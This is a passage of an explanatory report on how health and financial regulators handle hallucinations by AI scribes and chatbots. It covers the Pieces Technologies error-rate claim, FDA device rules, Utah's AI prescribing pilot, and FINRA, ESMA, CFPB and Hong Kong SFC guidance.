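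A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI model looked for possible severe hallucinations, and a physician reviewed only the summaries that this model flagged. This is a reasonable way to find errors, but the resulting rate leaves out any that the second model misses. If the model catches 80% of severe errors, Pieces would need to find none in 375,000 summaries instead of 300,000, or none in 600,000 if it catches half. Someone also has to measure the share it catches, for example by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the model flags.

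The company's spokesperson said Pieces had given the Texas investigators its calculations and supporting evidence. The arithmetic does not disprove Pieces's claim, but a hospital would have needed to ask questions before believing it, starting with how many summaries Pieces had checked and how often the second model missed an error.

### What counts as severe

The reported rate of severe errors can depend as much on the definition of "severe" as on the software. If a summary invents a penicillin allergy, one reviewer might call the error severe because it could deny the patient the best antibiotic in an emergency. Another might count only errors likely to kill or permanently injure someone, and would therefore report a lower rate for the same product and sample.

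For comparison, the physicians at the University of California, Davis, judged that 2.5% of their scribe's drafts, or 2,500 per 100,000, contained a hallucination that could seriously hurt the patient if it stayed in the note. The software and the task were different, so this does not refute Pieces's figure, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask how the terms were defined before concluding that one product is 2,500 times as safe.

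The number of severe errors also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54. At 1 per 100,000 statements, they would contain about 1,080 if each summary had 20 statements.

Pieces pointed out that the industry had no standard system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries and that the company had spent several years building its own. The lack of a standard is a fair defence against the charge that Pieces broke one, but it also means that no hospital could have compared Pieces' figure with a competitor's. The duty to publish definitions and methods addresses that problem directly, but the agreement sets no maximum error rate, so a company could comply while selling a much less accurate product.

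### Where American device law stops

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, could in principle examine such figures before a product goes on sale, but only if the software is legally a device. That depends on the software's intended purpose, so software can produce dangerous falsehoods without being classed as a device.

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. The FDA lists them as administrative support for a health facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide what to do. The effect on the products involved in these incidents is roughly as follows:

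| What the software does | Position under US device law |
| --- | --- |
| Records a visit and drafts the note | Usually outside, as record-keeping, unless it also interprets the record to diagnose or treat |
| Recommends diagnoses or treatments to a clinician | Outside if it meets four conditions |
| Analyses a scan or heart tracing | A device |
| Recommends diagnoses or treatments to patients | A device, although the FDA often chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk products |
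| Answers questions on any subject | Depends on whether the company offers it for a medical purpose |

The last row covers the chatbots in the Swiss and bromide cases. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because someone asks it about double vision. Patients who rely on one with little or no oversight from a clinician may therefore also have the least protection from the FDA.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for software used by clinicians. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. And it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

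Whether the FDA regulates software can depend on small differences in its purpose. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking and blood pressure can be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction.

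The fourth condition is the hardest for language models to meet. A traditional risk calculator can show its formula and the patient's numbers, so a doctor can redo the calculation by hand. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, or cite a study that does not support that answer. Some of the physicians who used CORA to answer dermatology questions were misled even though they had checked its citations.

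Other parts of the guidance are more demanding. The FDA recommends that companies describe the data behind the software and the results of clinical studies, and warn clinicians about missing or unexpected inputs. The agency also treats software as a device if it draws a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. That standard might be hard to meet with a model trained on much of the internet, but would be easier to meet with a system that answers only from named clinical guidelines.

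The guidance is not binding, however, and the 2026 version relaxed the agency's position in one respect. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. For example, the software might suggest one antibiotic based on symptoms and previous prescriptions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, and calls this unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". The agency reissued the document on 29 January.

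Showing a doctor a single diagnosis rather than three possible ones saves time, but it also removes a cue to compare them, because the doctor can simply agree instead of having to choose.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA asked outside experts about generative AI in November 2024. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records that the committee wanted companies to report hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors before a device goes on sale. The committee acknowledged that this may be difficult for a company that builds on another firm's model and knows little about how it was trained.

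The committee wanted automated monitoring of devices after they go on sale, to detect hallucinations and the harm they cause. It also discussed tracking how often clinicians correct the output, and releasing a device to a limited number of users before a wider launch. Such tracking would supply some of the evidence missing for ambient scribes, but most scribes are not devices and so fall outside the committee's advice.

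The committee said it was essential to keep a trained human "in the loop". But it warned that human-like output could lead people to rely too much on a device, and that training clinicians might not be enough to make a device safe. It wanted manufacturers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. The consumer group Public Citizen told the meeting that generative AI needed stricter oversight than existing rules provided.

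The next major step came almost two years later, on 18 August 2026, when the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper imposes no duties but asks for comments on how to assess these devices for risk, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework classifies a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

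This is a better guide to danger than a hallucination rate alone. A program that drafts flu vaccine reminders and one that orders chemotherapy might be wrong equally often, but the second needs stricter testing. The Chamber supports the general approach but insists that it should not cover software outside the legal definition of a device. That limit would not change how ordinary note-writing software is regulated.

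The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the advice as competing.

### Guidance for doctors and health services

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large generative models in January 2024 and updated it in 2025. It warned that these models can produce false, inaccurate, biased or incomplete statements that people then use to make decisions about their health, and that automation bias can lead clinicians to overlook errors. It also recommended that governments have a regulator assess and approve models intended for healthcare, and require independent audits after release when companies deploy them on a large scale.

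The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license and discipline doctors, placed more of the responsibility on individual doctors. Under the policy it adopted in April 2024, a doctor who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the resulting care and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's suggestion. Similarly, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, however it was drafted.

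Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, clinicians must review and correct the output before it enters the record, and hospitals and general practices must assess a product's safety before using it. The guidance also treats a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely to be a medical device, while one that only produces an easily checked transcript probably is not. A British company could therefore need to register a product that an American competitor sells as record-keeping software. Registration in the lowest device class relies largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, so it does not mean that a regulator has tested the notes.

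ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, ranked AI-enabled health technology first on its annual list of hazards for 2025. For 2026 it ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first, noting that people rely on them for healthcare although nobody has validated or regulated them for that purpose. The ranking reflects expert judgement about risk, not a count of injuries.

### Utah loosens the review in stages

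Most of this guidance assumes that a clinician looks at the output before it can affect a patient. In October 2026, Utah began an experiment that gradually removes that step. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, as part of a service starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The physician's role changes as the number of patients grows:

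| Patients | Physician's review | Most that a perfect record could show, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Serious errors affect fewer than about 3% of patients |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Fewer than about 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three. Even if the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, as many as 3 in 100 could be seriously wrong. From the 101st patient onwards, a patient may already have started the treatment by the time the physician discovers a mistake. Once the review covers only a weekly sample, most patients will use a prescription that no physician has seen. If the AI treats 1,000 people in a week and a physician checks 50, 95% of any bad prescriptions will go unreviewed.

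That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, because the harm from a wrong choice is usually mild and reversible, and the short list prevents the AI from inventing a drug. The physician also begins with a complete record of the early cases, so the state has better evidence than most hospitals have about their scribes. The same schedule would be reckless for a blood thinner, where one error in 200 could kill people. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision.

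The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the launch, relaxes state rules only for the service described in Nolla's proposal, and states that it is not an endorsement. Federal law still applies. A user who suffers physical harm can still seek compensation from Nolla under any law the agreement does not waive, so the company still has a financial reason to prevent errors as physicians become less involved.

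### Is a clinician's review enough?

The case for relying on clinicians is that the doctor was in the room, can recognise a drug that nobody discussed, and was already responsible for notes typed by a person. No regulator can anticipate every patient, and requiring approval for each update to an AI scribe could delay improvements that remove errors. A reviewed AI draft also only needs to be as good as the note the doctor would have written.

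Critics reply that this makes clinicians legally responsible for errors without making the errors easier to find. The product's main benefit is saving time, and a doctor who checked every line against a recording would lose much of it. Training may not help enough either, as the Pakistani trial suggested. If the medical board holds the doctor accountable, the vendor has less reason to fix the product, particularly if its contract requires customers to check everything.

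Some arithmetic shows how good the review would have to be. The Davis physicians judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that posed a serious risk if uncorrected. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and starts from drafts of that quality:

| Share of serious errors the doctor catches | Notes signed with a serious error | How often this doctor signs one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 in 190 | About every two weeks |
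| 99% | 1 in 1,900 | Every four or five months |
| 99.98% | about 1 in 100,000 | About once in 20 years |

Only the last row matches the rate that Pieces advertised. A reader who catches 90% of serious errors is already careful by the standards of the experiments with planted errors, and nobody has shown that clinicians do even that well in ordinary practice. Many of the remaining errors would do no damage, because another clinician would notice them or the information would never affect treatment. Even so, the table is a reason to reduce errors in the draft as well as to ask doctors to be more careful.

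Since January 2025, California has required clinics to add a disclaimer to messages that generative AI writes to patients about their care, and to explain how to contact a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt. But an edited reply can still stay close to the AI's draft, as it did in the experiment with oncologists, and the patient would not be warned that AI had influenced it.

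The critics are right that a signature is weak evidence that anyone caught the errors. Review can still protect some patients, even if a doctor removes only half of the false statements. Hospitals could measure how much review helps by keeping some recordings, with patients' consent, and comparing them with the drafts and the signed notes. Counting only corrections, as the FDA's advisers discussed, would be cheaper, but the results would be as hard to interpret as the editing data from Davis.

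## How financial regulators responded

Most financial regulators applied existing rules to language models instead of writing new ones. Under those rules, a bank or broker is generally responsible for what it tells customers, whether the information comes from an employee, a leaflet or a chatbot. Firms still had to give accurate information, recommend only what suited the client, and supervise anything that communicated on their behalf. Hong Kong's securities regulator also asked firms to have a person check some kinds of output before clients see it.

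The duty of suitability also covers advice that contains no hallucination. For example, a chatbot could describe a risky fund correctly but give unsuitable advice by recommending it to a retired client who cannot afford a loss.

### The American consumer bureau's chatbot report

In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects people who use bank accounts, loans and similar products, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*. It found that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. Customers told the agency about wasted time, wrong information and avoidable fees. Some got stuck in "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated itself and offered no way to reach a person.

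Most of this had little to do with language models, because much of the industry was using rule-based chatbots, which match a menu choice or keyword to a preset reply. The few exceptions included Wells Fargo, which had announced an assistant that used language models to process customers' messages, and Morgan Stanley, which was testing a GPT-4 tool for its own advisers.

The CFPB quoted eight complaints dated from June 2020 to January 2023, seven of which predate ChatGPT. Most describe a failure to help. One customer, whose credit card payment was due that day, expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles".

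Two complaints describe something closer to a false answer. In October 2022 someone wrote that an automated system had confirmed their credit report was unlocked, yet a mortgage company still could not obtain it. In January 2023 another customer reported being told twice through a bank's chat service that they would receive a credit for a disputed transaction within 48 hours, but no dispute ever appeared on the account. That customer mentioned "agents", so people may have made the promises. None of the eight complaints shows that a language model was involved.

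The agency based its warning about language models on tests of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and concluded that in banking they were "an unreliable source for responding to customers". The warning was sensible in 2023, but it did not draw on a measured error rate for any bank's product.

The CFPB also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate that users need to verify the models' output. The agency put the responsibility on the bank. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer where the law requires accurate information, the bank may be violating that law and may be liable.

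A footnote states that the report imposes no obligations and interprets no law, so it created no duties for the Trump administration's 2025 cutbacks at the agency to remove. The cutbacks matter more for enforcement, since consumer finance laws protect a misinformed customer only if somebody applies them.

### The Taxpayer Advocate's warning

On 11 June 2024, Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, warned people not to rely solely on tax advice from AI. She leads an office within the IRS, the US tax agency, that represents taxpayers' interests. Shaw reports in *Do Not ‘Solely Rely’ on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* that Collins thought AI assistants might misinterpret complex law or overlook a taxpayer's particular circumstances. Collins cited the Washington Post's test of the TurboTax and H&R Block assistants as an example.

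H&R Block told Shaw that its staff monitored questions and feedback daily and had not seen a significant number of incorrect or irrelevant answers. This assurance has the same weakness as Intuit's.

Collins's warning did not require either company to act, so checking the answers was left to taxpayers, many of whom had asked a chatbot because they did not know the answer. The IRS was more cautious with its own bots, which choose from predetermined responses and so cannot invent a tax rule.

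### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry's own regulator for American brokerage firms. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA created no new requirements but reminded firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It cited Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, and Rule 2210, whose standards for communications with the public apply whether a person or a program wrote the message. The rules also apply when a firm buys the AI from another company, including as a feature of a product it already uses.

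FINRA also told firms to evaluate a tool before deploying it, but did not set an acceptable error rate or a method of testing.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) gives more practical advice. FINRA warns that hallucinations, such as a wrong account of a rule or wrong data about a client or the market, can affect decisions. It says firms "may want to consider" testing for accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used, and having people check the results.

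The stored outputs could be the most useful of these. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw what ChatGPT had told him, but a broker with a complete log could retrieve the answer a client complained about and look for other clients who received the same one.

According to FINRA, brokerage firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. Employees can check a summary against the original before passing anything on, although the experiments with doctors suggest they may not always do so.

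*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the next edition of FINRA's oversight report, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA was particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out several steps with little or no human involvement and can compound a hallucinated error. For example, an agent might misread a client's cash balance, use the wrong figure to calculate how much the client can invest, and then place an order.

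FINRA suggested keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, and giving someone clear authority to shut the agents down. Without access to the trading system, the agent in the example would still get the balance wrong, but it could not place the order.

### The European statement

On 30 May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, addressed to firms that serve ordinary investors. It applied MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and warned that hallucinated information could lead to misleading advice, unexpected risks and missed opportunities.

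ESMA cited research from May 2023 in which ChatGPT hallucinated in about 19.5% of its responses. ESMA did not describe the questions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinates when giving investment advice.

Under the statement, firms should tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot, test their AI tools for accuracy, and keep records of how they use AI and of any related complaints. The statement also covers employees who use ChatGPT or a similar tool without their managers' knowledge. Because of such use, a firm that has never approved a chatbot may still send its clients text that one wrote.

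ESMA wants firms to ensure beforehand that the information supplied to an AI system, or used by it, is accurate. Firms should also check afterwards, with sufficient frequency, how the system delivers information to clients. Neither control requires a person to read each answer before the client receives it.

Gap's report contained the right figures, so accurate source material would not have prevented Bing's errors about the company. Testing before launch might have exposed the weakness. Later checks might have caught individual mistakes, but only after someone had received them.

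### Hong Kong's human review

In June 2023, Julia Leung, chief executive of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), reminded fund managers that firms would be held responsible for problems arising from generative AI, according to KPMG's *Hong Kong regulator reminds industry to ensure generative AI is used responsibly* (2023). On 12 November 2024, the SFC issued a circular setting specific conditions, effective immediately.

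The circular generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses of a language model. The law firm Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) sets out what a firm must then do:

- validate the model and keep monitoring it, so that its accuracy is good enough for the particular use;
- have a person review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user;
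- test whether the answer changes when someone asks the same thing in different words;
- remind users of a client-facing tool, every time they use it, that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

Testing with different wording can reveal whether an answer depends on how the question is phrased, which a single trial would miss. ChatGPT reassured the Swiss patient but warned about stroke when his doctors asked a more pointed question. Similarly, investors should get compatible answers whether they ask if a bond is "safe" or how it could lose money.

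Firms planning a high-risk use may also have to notify the SFC, because its rules require them to report significant changes to their business. In the circular, the SFC warns firms not to rely on a vendor's claim that a product eliminates hallucinations, and to assess its reliability themselves. Testing must cover every step from the user's question to the answer, including any document search. Magesh and colleagues' results for legal research tools support both precautions.

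Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that the requirement for human review may allow some flexibility depending on the use, and that the SFC promised to be pragmatic with firms that needed time to update their procedures.

### What must happen before the client sees an answer

The four authorities ask for different things at the point where a false statement could still be stopped:

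| Authority | Before an answer reaches the client | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFPB | No AI-specific check; existing consumer law applies | Research report, no obligations |
| FINRA | Evaluate the tool before deployment and supervise its use; human review of outputs is a suggestion | Reminder of binding rules, plus advice |
| ESMA | Check the information the system uses, test the tool and disclose that it is AI | Guidance on binding EU law |
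| Hong Kong's SFC | For advice, recommendations and research, a person checks the facts, with some flexibility | Specific conditions for licensed firms |

If a broker's chatbot told a client that a fund with a 2% exit fee had none, a client who withdrew $10,000 would unexpectedly lose $200. FINRA's standards would apply to the message as if an employee had written it. ESMA would expect the firm to have given the system the correct fee and tested its answers, and later checks might reveal the error.

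In Hong Kong, the protection against a chatbot misstating a fund's fee would depend largely on why the client asked. If the chatbot was recommending the fund, a person should normally have checked the statement first. If the client already owned the fund and only wanted to know the fee, the answer might not count as advice. The SFC's list of high-risk uses is not exhaustive, so a cautious firm could still treat such questions as high-risk. But the strictest protection may not cover a factual error that costs a client money when the chatbot made no recommendation.

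### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, alleging that they had made false claims about their own use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". These were not hallucination cases. A company can exaggerate its use of AI without having a language model or using one to write its advertisements.

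AI washing and chatbot errors require different evidence. To prove AI washing, a regulator compares a firm's advertising with the technology the firm actually uses. To prove that a chatbot misinformed a customer, the regulator needs the chatbot's answer and the correct information, and may also need to know what the firm did to prevent the error. A firm could describe its chatbot honestly and still be responsible if the chatbot quoted a client the wrong fee.

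Cases about how a company markets its AI can also involve hallucinations. Texas's case against Pieces Technologies concerned the hallucination rate the company claimed for its product. A broker that advertised a chatbot as never wrong would risk the same kind of case even before a client lost money. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises brokers to keep descriptions of their AI accurate and balanced because other regulators have brought AI-washing charges.

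The CFPB's report, FINRA's notice and ESMA's statement describe no penalty against a firm for a hallucinated statement to a customer. They don't establish whether a financial regulator has imposed one, because all three date from before July 2024 and none is a record of enforcement. Such a penalty would also be hard to recognise because regulators are relying on existing rules. A regulator could punish a broker for a misleading message or poor supervision without recording that a language model wrote the message, since the violation would be the same if a person had written it.

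### Existing rules or specific ones

Rules that apply regardless of the technology have a practical advantage because nobody has to establish what kind of program a firm was using. The tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* without knowing what kind of chatbot the airline used. A rule written only for language models would have required it to determine first whether the chatbot was one. General rules also cover the scripted bots behind most of the CFPB's complaints, and regulators do not have to rewrite them whenever the software changes.

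Specific requirements can be expensive to meet. Debevoise expected some firms to need significantly larger compliance budgets to meet Hong Kong's requirements. Human review is especially costly for a product whose main attraction is an instant, cheap answer. The CFPB cited savings of about 70 cents for each conversation that a chatbot handles instead of a person, a figure from a 2017 forecast. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each answer, the review costs $1, which is more than the saving.

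That calculation is an argument against reviewing every answer about a balance or a branch's opening hours. The argument is much weaker for investment advice, where one mistake can cost a client thousands and the firm may earn enough from the account to pay for a careful review. The SFC's decision to reserve human review for high-risk uses is therefore reasonable, though a hurried reviewer may approve an answer that reads well but is wrong.

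General duties also have a weakness, because they specify the result a firm must achieve but not how to achieve it. In Switzerland, for example, the financial regulator, FINMA, had issued no specific opinion on chatbots, according to *Deploying banking chatbots* (Jotterand, 2024). It expected AI to be reliable and explainable, and left firms to work out what that meant in practice.

Existing law can also leave it unclear who must compensate a misinformed customer. Jotterand explains that a Swiss judge could strike out a clause in which a bank disclaims liability for its own slight negligence, but the bank may exclude liability for slight negligence by an "auxiliary", someone who helps it perform the contract. Different companies may supply a chatbot's model, supply its data and run the system. Whether any of them is an auxiliary depends on the details, so the customer could face a long contract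 dispute before recovering any money.

A more serious weakness of relying on existing rules is that liability deters a firm only if someone discovers the error, and a misinformed customer may never do so. Existing rules are good enough for deciding who is responsible once a false answer is discovered. AI-specific rules are most useful for finding false answers that nobody complains about.

Keeping logs and regularly checking a sample of answers would do this and cost less than reviewing every message. A firm that checked 500 randomly chosen answers a month against its own fee schedules and product documents would learn roughly how often its chatbot was wrong, and could correct the mistakes with the affected customers. ESMA already expects firms to keep records and carry out later checks, while FINRA only suggests it. Requiring firms to report the results to their regulator would also begin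 to show whether few losses have been documented because chatbots are accurate or because errors go unnoticed.
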